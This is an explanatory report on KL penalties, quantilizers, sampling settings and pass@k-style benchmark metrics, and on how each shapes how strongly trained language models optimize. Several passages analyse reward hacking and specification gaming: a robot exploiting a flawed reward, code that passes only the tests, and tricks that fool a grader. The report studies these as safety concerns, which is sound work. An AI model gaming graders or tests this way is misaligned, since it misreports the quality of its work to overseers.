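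Bounding the reward removes the problem in theory, but it can introduce a new error. For example, a trading system with bounded rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both get the minimum reward.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, instead replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence,

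D_α(π‖π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ π(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α)

where α is greater than 1. This counts large increases in probability more heavily. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, the Rényi divergence with α = 2 is 9.2 at t = 100, 11.5 at t = 1,000 and 18.4 at t = 1,000,000, so it rises where the KL divergence falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on it keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward model, higher values of α also kept the training reward closer to the true reward than a KL penalty did.

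### Quantilizers

As α grows, the Rényi divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest factor by which the policy raises any option's probability. An older proposal by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, limits that factor directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her quantilizer as an agent that ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. The trusted distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action.

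A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so it also grows by a factor of at most 1/q, even if the utility function leaves the harm out and nobody knows what it is. Choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

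The table compares a quantilizer with a KL-regularized policy on an unusual option that starts at 1,000 to 1 against.

| Extra reward for the unusual option | KL-regularized policy, β = 0.1 | Quantilizer, top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.10% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.11% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.27% | 1% |
| 1 | 96% | 1% |

*Share of choices that go to the unusual option.*

The quantilizer responds to the ranking of the options but not to the size of the gap between them. It is therefore more likely than the KL-regularized policy to take a tiny gain through strange behaviour, and far less likely to take a large one. Like a hard maximizer, it acts on small gains, but the top fraction q caps how often it does so. With q at 0.1%, it would take the unusual option nearly every time.

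The guarantee still holds when errors are heavy-tailed, but the benefit may disappear. Kwa and colleagues also analyse picking at random among replies that score above a threshold, which amounts to quantilizing. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail than utility does, raising the threshold eventually brings true utility back to the reference policy's average, so the quantilizer does no better than the people it learned from.

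MIRI notes that quantilizers also do poorly in repeated games. An agent that picks from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence up to 10 billion times more likely than it is under the base distribution. Choosing once among whole ten-step plans limits the factor to 10, but requires a trusted distribution over those plans.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose a quantilizer's q. Lowering q seems to improve performance but increases the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no special reason to build successors that quantilize. Taylor responds to a related worry, that a quantilizer might hand its task to a maximizer, by arguing that it will rarely do so if this is improbable under the trusted distribution. But if that distribution is a learned imitator, it may give too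 much probability to simple behaviour that people would never show, and a quantilizer can multiply the error by 1/q.

*How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that a quantilizer's guarantee depends on how the reward is wrong. The guarantee is useful if the reward overrates behaviour by leaving out harms but no large benefits. If the reward may also leave out unlimited benefits, human behaviour can look acceptable on average because hidden benefits offset hidden harms. A quantilizer might then keep the harms and lose the benefits, so only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

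Carey tested quantilizers that imitated the best-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the true aim was to travel far without falling. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning leaned forward and fell over. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true aim than the reinforcement learning agents.

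The quantilizer that used the top 1% did much better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task in which Taylor's guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes exact sampling from the trusted distribution, but Carey's agents had to learn that distribution from a limited number of recordings, only 380 for pinball.

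## Which training penalties and sampling settings developers use

A KL penalty can hold a policy near human-like behaviour, but several published training recipes now leave it out. Developers who keep the penalty, or control entropy in some other way, mostly do so to make training work better.

### Published recipes since 2022

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described the classic training method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They trained the model to imitate human-written answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise its score from a reward model. A KL penalty with β = 0.02 discouraged it from diverging from the imitation-trained version, to prevent it from over-optimizing the reward model. This β isn't directly comparable with those below, because a reward model's scores have no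 fixed scale, while a maths grader typically gives 0 or 1.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with a β of 0.001, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, which divided the 10,400-step run into 26 periods. If every period had reached its optimum, the resets would have made the penalty equivalent to a β of about 0.00004. An option with initial odds of 1,000 to 1 against it would then have needed only about 0.0003 more reward to become as likely as the usual one. Training probably stopped well short of those optima, but the resets still made the penalty weaker than the published β suggests.

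*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the penalty that pulls a model toward its starting point and so toward human-like text. The paper argues that a model learning to reason at length should move far from that starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. *DAPO* also raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% to prevent entropy collapse, in which a model's outputs lose most of their randomness.

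In its December 2025 report on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the best strength of the penalty varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for maths.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and maths problems, describes training without a KL penalty because the policy and a reference model would not both fit in the memory of two H100 graphics processors. Chen and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* and control entropy by adjusting the clipping limits. By contrast, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a KL coefficient (β) of 0.04 for its GRPO baseline in small controlled experiments, and 0.001 when it trains a language model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

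| Recipe | β | Other control of randomness | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 0.02 | None described here | Avoid over-optimizing the reward model |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 0.001, with resets | Samples at temperature 1 | Balance exploration and stability |
| DAPO (2025) | None | Higher upper clipping limit | Let the model move; prevent entropy collapse |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Varies by domain | None described here | Stable training |
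| Chen and colleagues (2026) | 0 | Clipping limits that change during training | Control entropy |
| *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO baseline | 0.04 | None described here | Stable reuse of each batch |
| *Aryabhata 2* (2026) | None | Higher upper clipping limit | Save memory |

The 2026 entries are a small model report and two research papers, so they are weak evidence about what the largest developers do now.

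### Exploration, stability and safety

InstructGPT's penalty comes closest to a safety measure, because it limits how far a model can exploit a flawed grader. Such exploitation seems less of a worry when a program checks the answer to a maths problem, but it is still a concern in coding, where a model can write code that works only on the tests.

The later recipes have other aims. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes GRPO for lacking a way to adjust entropy in either direction. Its own method is meant to raise entropy on hard problems, so that the model tries unlikely lines of reasoning, and to steady entropy when training becomes erratic. Neither aim requires the finished model to spread its probability across many outputs, and the recipe from Chen and colleagues lowers entropy again in the second half of training.

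A KL penalty used for stability may not tie a model to anything human-like. *Target Policy Optimization* trains models from scratch in its controlled experiments, so the penalty ties each model to the version of itself that produced the current batch. Without the penalty, GRPO's errors grew during training when the reward came only at the end of a task. The penalty helped there, but it limits how far the model moves on each batch rather than where it ends up.

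None of the purposes stated in the table is to stop a finished model from behaving strangely for small gains. A penalty might still have that effect, but a developer who adopted it to stabilize training has little reason to keep it when another method does that better.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the KL coefficient β, the reference model, the entropy controls or the reward scale for their current flagship models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the last round of training included a KL penalty, let alone calculate how large a reward gap would outweigh it.

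### When the code applies a different penalty

A published β may not match the penalty applied in training. Training code cannot add up the KL divergence over every possible reply, so it estimates the divergence from the replies the model writes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that common ways of doing this do not apply the intended penalty.

They study two estimators. If r is the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the current model's, then

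K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

Suppose the model picks one of two options 50% of the time and the reference picks it 25% of the time. K1 is 0.69 when the model picks that option and −0.41 when it picks the other. K3 is 0.19 and 0.09 in the same two cases. Both average 0.144, the true KL divergence, but K3 is popular because it varies less from sample to sample.

An estimate of the divergence that is right on average can still push the model in the wrong direction during training. InstructGPT's code subtracted the estimate from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. When the estimate is added to the loss, the software accounts for how a change to the model alters the estimate for tokens already sampled, but not for how the change alters which tokens the model samples.

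The table shows the average pull on an option's logit, calculated for two simple cases. A positive number means the model moves back toward the reference, and a negative one means it moves further away. The last column shows what Shah and colleagues observed in training.

| Estimator and placement | Model 50%, reference 25% | Model 99%, reference 90% | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (correct) | 0.275 | 0.024 | Stable |
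| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the loss | 0.25 | 0.09 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.025 | −0.066 | Collapse |

When the K1 estimate of the KL penalty is in the loss, its average pull toward the reference model is zero at any β. A developer could therefore report a β of 1 even though the term only adds noise. Shah and colleagues tried this configuration on maths problems with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Training became unstable for Qwen2.5-7B at 0.1 and 1, and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every value except 0.1.

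Putting K3 in the reward can push the model further from the reference. In the 99% case, the model picks the alternative a tenth as often as the reference does. When the model does pick it, K3 is 6.7, so training penalizes that choice heavily and makes it even rarer. This may be why those runs collapsed.

The correct configuration, K1 in the reward, produced models that did better on maths and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions that were not part of the training. This configuration is correct when the model trains on replies it has just written. Many large training systems instead use replies from a slightly older copy of the model. None of the four configurations is exactly correct in that case, although Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can still stabilize the training.

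GRPO popularized putting K3 in the loss. This is stable, but it changes the optimum. For a one-token reply, the average gradient of K3 is exactly the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence with the two distributions swapped, so the optimum is the non-exponential one that GX-Chen and colleagues derived.

The difference between the two penalties can be large for rare options. In the earlier example, both penalties leave the unusual way to finish a task at 0.11% of choices when β = 0.1. When β = 0.002, its share rises to 13% under the intended penalty and about 80% under the swapped one. Suppose another option starts with a one-in-a-million chance and earns a full point more than the alternatives. When β = 0.1, its chance rises to about 2% under the intended penalty and 90% under the swapped one.

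This happens because the swapped divergence mainly penalizes a policy for giving low probability to the reference policy's usual behaviour. Putting 90% on a very rare option still leaves 10% for the usual behaviour, and at β = 0.1 the penalty is only about 0.23 in reward. Once the reward gap is larger than β, an option's rarity hardly affects the optimum.

The strongest argument for the KL penalty, that a bounded reward can't make a million-to-one option common at β = 0.1, doesn't apply to this version. In practice, training would rarely sample such an option, and the correspondence with the swapped divergence isn't exact for real replies, which have many tokens. But a developer who wants a KL penalty for safety should check how the code implements it, as well as the value of β. DeepSeek changed its estimator for V3.2 to remove the bias.

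### Temperature, top-p and greedy decoding

After training, a developer or customer can change how the program draws tokens from the model's probabilities. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 turns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for three tokens into 78%, 20% and 2%.

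Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. A top-p of 0.9 removes the third token in the example and raises the other two to 67% and 33%. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Greedy decoding, which most programs use when the temperature is zero, always takes the most likely token.

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, which need not be the one that leads to the most reward, so it is not hard maximization. It can also miss the most likely reply. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Yes" 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and with "No" 40% of the time, always followed by the same ending. Greedy decoding starts with "Yes" and produces a reply with a probability of 6%, although the "No" reply has a probability of 40%.

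Lowering the temperature also strengthens whichever preference the model has after training. If a single token decides between the usual and unusual ways, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the unusual way from 13% to 2% in the model trained with the intended penalty at β = 0.002, but raises it from 96% to 99.8% in the model trained at β = 0.001. A customer who lowers the temperature for reliability could therefore make a system more or less human-like, and can't tell which from the temperature setting.

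### What commercial APIs allow

Customers have lost some of this control. Anthropic began with a small restriction on its Claude models. According to its *Release Notes* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 did not accept temperature and top-p in the same request, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, went much further by returning an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Anthropic's release notes, *Claude Platform* (2026), confirm this in the entry for the next model, Opus 4.8, but give no reason. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, the restriction carries over from Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, for models released in November 2026, tells customers to leave out all three settings.

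According to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5*, customers who use the model through Amazon's cloud must leave temperature unset or at 1.0, must leave top-p unset or at 0.99 or higher, and can't use top-k. They therefore sample from something very close to the model's own distribution. Because they can't make the output greedy or more random, how deterministic it is depends almost entirely on training.

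Outside explanations of the change have little support. AI Beat (2026), a blog, says Anthropic considered these settings a poor way to control behaviour, but the sentence it quotes from Anthropic's guide only tells customers to omit them and use prompting instead. Another possible motive is watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical mark that identifies text as machine-written. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that text from the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack the company's watermark if the customer changed the sampling settings. But the notes don't connect this with the removal of the settings, and Opus 4.7 didn't get the watermark until more than six months after the model's release.

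The main remaining control is "effort", which sets how much a model thinks before it answers. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a model whose thinking customers can turn up or down but not off. If the theory of costly computation applies, more effort could bring a model closer to hard maximization than lowering the temperature did, but Anthropic's documentation includes no test of this.

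Other developers had earlier restricted or discouraged changes to sampling settings for reasoning models. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.2 (December 2025), customers could set temperature and top-p only with reasoning switched off. Google left temperature adjustable for Gemini 3, but its guide (November 2025) strongly recommended the default of 1.0 because lower values could cause loops or worse reasoning. DeepSeek's API for R1 accepted a temperature setting, but the setting had no effect. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can still choose any setting.

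OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the three settings for Opus 4.7 without returning an error. A researcher who used it to compare Opus 4.7 at temperatures of 0 and 1 could unknowingly compare the default with itself.

### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Customers who set the temperature to zero usually wanted identical outputs but often didn't get them. According to the blog post *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), Anthropic told customers that this setting had never guaranteed identical outputs.

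Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In double precision, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers for each request. Two identical requests can therefore produce slightly different logits if the server is busier for one of them. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference is enough to change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different token.

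Horace He and colleagues asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were the same. In one speed test, this change increased the run time from 26 seconds to 42.

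Rounding errors can switch the answer between "Queens" and "New York City" when the two are nearly tied, but they are far too small to overturn a clear preference, so this variation has almost nothing to do with softness.

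## What benchmark scores reward

Leaderboards count success over repeated attempts in three main ways, and each rewards a different kind of consistency. If a model solves a given task with probability p on each independent attempt, then averaging over the tasks in a benchmark gives:

- pass@1 = average of p
- pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = average of p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Nobody knows p exactly, so testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, give unbiased estimates for both scores:

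- pass@k = average of 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)
- pass^k = average of C(c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If 7 attempts out of 10 succeed, there are 120 ways to choose three of them. All three attempts succeed in 35 of these and all three fail in one, so the estimates are 29% for pass^3 and 99% for pass@3.

Most agent benchmarks report pass@1. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists ToolBench, API-Bank, AgentBench and the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench as reporting only single-run success. Pass@k comes from code generation, where a developer can run unit tests on many candidate programs and keep one that works. Pass^k suits jobs such as customer service, where the agent gets one attempt per customer. Some newer benchmarks, such as *T1-Bench* (2026), report both.

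### Two agents with the same pass@1

Suppose agent A succeeds on every task with probability 0.7, while agent B always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass@2 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| pass^2 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| pass@8 | 0.9999 | 0.70 |
| pass^8 | 0.06 | 0.70 |

A leaderboard that reports only pass@1 doesn't distinguish between agents with the same average accuracy but different consistency. If an agent solves a task with probability p, its chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts (pass@2) is 1 − (1 − p)², and its chance of succeeding both times (pass^2) is p². These sum to 2p, so across a benchmark pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to twice pass@1. If two agents have the same pass@1, the one with the higher pass@2 therefore has a pass^2 that is lower by the same amount, and an agent can raise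 both scores only by becoming more accurate.

### When concentrating on one answer pays

Sharpening a model means moving all its probability to the answer it already gives most often. Its pass@1 then equals the share of questions on which that answer is right, so the score rises if this share is higher than the model's average success rate before sharpening.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 questions, a model answers each of 60 questions correctly 60% of the time. On each of the other 40, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time.

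| Score | Before sharpening | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 48% | 60% |
| pass@8 | 98% | 60% |
| pass^8 | 1% | 60% |

If there were instead 40 questions of the first kind and 60 of the second, sharpening would lower pass@1 from 42% to 40%.

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives 60% of the time are right 60% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Sharpening never lowers such a model's pass@1. If it gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, sampling is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while always giving the first answer is right 60% of the time. But Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident, and sharpening is then less likely to help.

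All of this concerns a model's final answers, and its wording can still vary freely.

Majority voting gets the benefit of sharpening without changing the model. The developer samples k answers and submits the most common one, a score known as maj@k. With two possible answers and a 60% chance of the right one, the majority is right 65% of the time with three votes and 73% with nine. If the chance is 40%, voting lowers accuracy to 35% with three votes and 27% with nine. With enough votes, the unsharpened model in the example of 100 questions would also score 60%. Where voting is allowed, the sharpened model's only advantage is that it uses less compute, because it needs one attempt per question.

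With a very large number of votes, sharpening can't raise maj@k, because it leaves the most common answer unchanged. To raise it, training has to make the right answer the most common one on some questions. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers have seen reinforcement learning improve pass@1 or maj@k while pass@k stayed flat. They attributed this to training that promoted a right answer from among the model's top few, which goes beyond sharpening but doesn't add a new skill.

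### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

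In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition maths problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

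In the last 300 steps, the model gained about 3 points of pass@1 on new problems and lost more than 4 points of pass@256. After training, more Minerva problems had success rates near 100%, and more had success rates of exactly zero. The model had moved partway from agent A toward agent B.

Entropy collapse explains only part of this. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so it didn't preserve breadth either.

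The paper's own results show that its claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark is too strong. In its comparison of six training algorithms, three of the trained models scored between 69.2% and 69.7% on pass@256 on the new problems, against 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, all six scored slightly above the base. The GRPO model in that comparison has the same scores as the one at step 150 in the table, so trained models may fall clearly behind the base only with longer training.

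Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts lucky guesses. A base model given hundreds of attempts at a maths problem can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They had another language model check the reasoning and counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the DAPO recipe beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

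Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved, but less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sound solution. Samples this small can't settle the matter for harder benchmarks. Their coding results answer the objection better, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. But Wen and colleagues cite another group whose trained model kept its lead on a coding benchmark, so the evidence on code is also mixed.

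*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B stayed well ahead of their base models. Its results go only up to k = 16, though, and Yue and colleagues usually saw the curves cross at larger k.

The most useful reply is by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They point out that raising a problem's success rate from p adds to pass@k at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 256, this is about 198 when p is 0.001 and practically zero when p is 1/8. A problem the model solves once in eight tries therefore has almost nothing left to contribute to pass@256. Ordinary training goes on working on it anyway and keeps concentrating the model on the solutions it already favours. (One success in eight tries could also be luck on a much harder problem, so the cut-off is less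 clean than they suggest.)

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through a set of maths problems. Between the 5th and the 20th pass, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

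Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to solve. But such training has no successes to reward, so it can only make the model's wrong attempts less likely. A simpler explanation may be that this spreads probability over alternatives the base model already had.

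On either reading, a developer who cared only about pass@1 would have had little reason to continue after the 5th pass. Most of the narrowing in that run came with almost no improvement in pass@1.

### Training directly for pass@k

Developers can also make pass@k the training reward. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) sort a model's replies into groups of k and give every reply the best reward in its group. A wrong reply then gets credit if it shares a group with a right one, so the model is penalized less for trying approaches that fail. They then replace the random grouping with an exact formula for the average result. With 32 replies per problem and k = 8, the total training signal is strongest when 25% of replies are right, compared with 50% in ordinary training.

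The table gives pass@1 after each kind of training. The scores for the two Qwen models are on logic and number puzzles, and those for Seed1.5-VL-Small, an internal version of a ByteDance model, are on visual reasoning.

| Model | Before | pass@1 training | pass@k training | pass@k, then pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7% | 12.9% | 17.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.9% | 45.2% | 44.5% | 46.8% |
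| Seed1.5-VL-Small | 62.9% | 63.7% | 63.0% | 64.4% |

Pass@k training kept entropy fairly high, while pass@1 training drove it down. For the two stronger models, pass@k training alone gave slightly lower pass@1 than ordinary training, and doing both in turn gave the best result, though the extra round of training may account for some of that lead. Much of the 7B model's large gain came from one category, crypto puzzles, where it scored 1.2% after pass@1 training and 96.9% after both stages. The 32B model reached 95.8% there with pass@1 training alone. The smaller model seems to have been stuck until it explored more.

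Pass@1 and pass@k both rise with p on any single problem, but they can conflict across problems because the same network has to solve all of them. Pass@k rises with p at the rate k(1 − p)^(k−1), which for k = 8 gives a problem at p = 0.1 nearly 5 million times the weight of one at p = 0.9. If learning the hard problem makes the model worse at the easy one, training for pass@8 favors the hard one. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that, under conditions of this kind, a small enough pass@k update raises pass@k and lowers pass@1, and gives an example in which training for pass@5 has this effect.

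Training for pass^k would reverse the weights, because p^k rises at a rate of k·p^(k−1). A developer competing on pass^8 would gain almost nothing by slightly raising the success rate of a task at 10%, but a lot by doing the same for a task at 90%.

### τ-bench and the reward for repeating a success

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks from the AI company Sierra. An agent talks to a customer played by a language model, follows a written company policy, and uses software tools to change orders or flight bookings. It passes if its messages contain the information the customer needed and the database ends up in the one correct state. The wording and order of the conversation can vary freely.

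GPT-4o, the best model tested, had a pass^1 (the same as pass@1) of 61% on the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had found every task equally hard, as agent A did, its pass^8 would have been 2%. If it had been like agent B, its pass^8 would have been 61%. GPT-4o was between the two.

Yao and colleagues ran the agents at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so most of the inconsistency can't have come from deliberate randomness in the agent. The customer phrased things differently from run to run, and the agent couldn't handle every version.

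Researchers have since used pass^k to evaluate newer models. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a successor of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. Agent A would score 49% on this measure and agent B 100%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also uses τ-bench. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports pass^k on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, for models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi 2.5, both from 2026.

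| Model | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

*The last column is the cube of pass^1.*

All three models are closer to agent B than to agent A. The best and worst models are also further apart on pass^3 (about 26 points) than on pass^1 (about 19), so ranking by pass^3 would reward the leader more.

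Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then tested whether removing randomness makes an agent reliable. They set the temperature to zero for three smaller models and stopped batch size from affecting the calculations. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Pass^1 moved in the same direction as Pass^3 for all three models. These results fit the arithmetic of sharpening, which helps a model if its most likely action is usually right and hurts it if that action is often wrong.

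Clearer instructions did more for the stronger models. Rewriting the tasks to state what the grader would check raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3%. Some of the apparent randomness came from models making reasonable guesses about ambiguous requests.

### Correctness, low entropy or both

Competition on pass@1 favours correct answers, and favours low entropy only where the model's most likely answer is right. Competition on pass^k more strongly favours getting the same result each time, but a model that fails a task on every attempt still scores zero on it. Neither metric rewards repeating the same wording. Pass@k rewards variety, but Chen, Qin and colleagues call pass@1 the more important metric in practice and use pass@k training mainly as a step toward improving it.

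Developers train for these scores. With pass/fail rewards, the average reward in RLVR is pass@1 on the training problems. ByteDance researchers tried pass@k training on an internal model, and *CAST* (2026) trains tool-using agents to be more reliable and scores them by pass^k. But none of these papers describes a developer lowering entropy to raise a leaderboard score. Published efforts to control entropy mostly aim to preserve it. *DAPO*, for example, raised its clipping limit to prevent entropy collapse. Petrenko and colleagues also found that runs which kept their entropy during training ended up more accurate. The low entropy of trained models looks more like a side effect of training for correctness than a requirement of benchmark competition.

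These scores also depend little on how a model responds to small differences in value, because a soft policy can do almost as well as a hard maximizer on pass/fail tasks. An extra 0.01 of quality raises a pass/fail score only if it turns a fail into a pass. A trick that fools the grader turns a fail into a pass, so it adds a full point on all three scores, and a fairly soft policy can gain nearly as much from it as a hard maximizer.

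## Whether users and buyers reward predictable systems

Developers also compete for customers, who judge a system by using it. Surveys and interviews suggest that customers want AI systems to be correct more reliably, which is different from wanting them to be less random.

Unreliability was the most common worry in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), a study of 80,508 Claude users. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. People from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages, and Claude-based classifiers sorted their answers.

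The interviewer asked people whether AI could develop in ways that would go against what they valued. Unreliability came up in 26.7% of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). People raised 2.3 concerns on average, so unreliability was not always their main one. In a separate count of remarks made at any point in the interview, 37% of people said unreliability got in the way of good decisions, while 22% said AI helped with making them. About four in five of those who complained about unreliability had experienced it themselves.

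The category covers invented facts, false citations, inaccurate answers and the work of checking them. These are errors, and a system can make the same error consistently. One Brazilian employee had to take photos to convince an AI that it was wrong, so the complaint was about a system that stuck to its answer. The category would not include a model that worded a correct answer differently each time.

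The respondents were volunteers who still used Claude, so the study probably missed many people who had given up on it because of its mistakes.

### The same result, the same words or more zeal

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The shop wants the agent to decide the same case correctly every time, so it rewards outcome consistency. If it also wants identical wording, perhaps to reproduce a decision for an auditor, it rewards low entropy. It rewards hard maximization only if it wants the agent to save as much money as possible by any means the agent can find.

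Buyers have a good reason to pay for consistent outcomes even when accuracy stays the same. If an agent always solves the same 70% of cases, like agent B in the benchmark example, the shop can test it on each kind of case, give it the ones it solves and leave the rest to staff. If it has a 70% chance on every case, like agent A, someone has to check every refund. Anthropic's respondents complained about this kind of checking, although the study didn't ask them to choose between the two types of agent.

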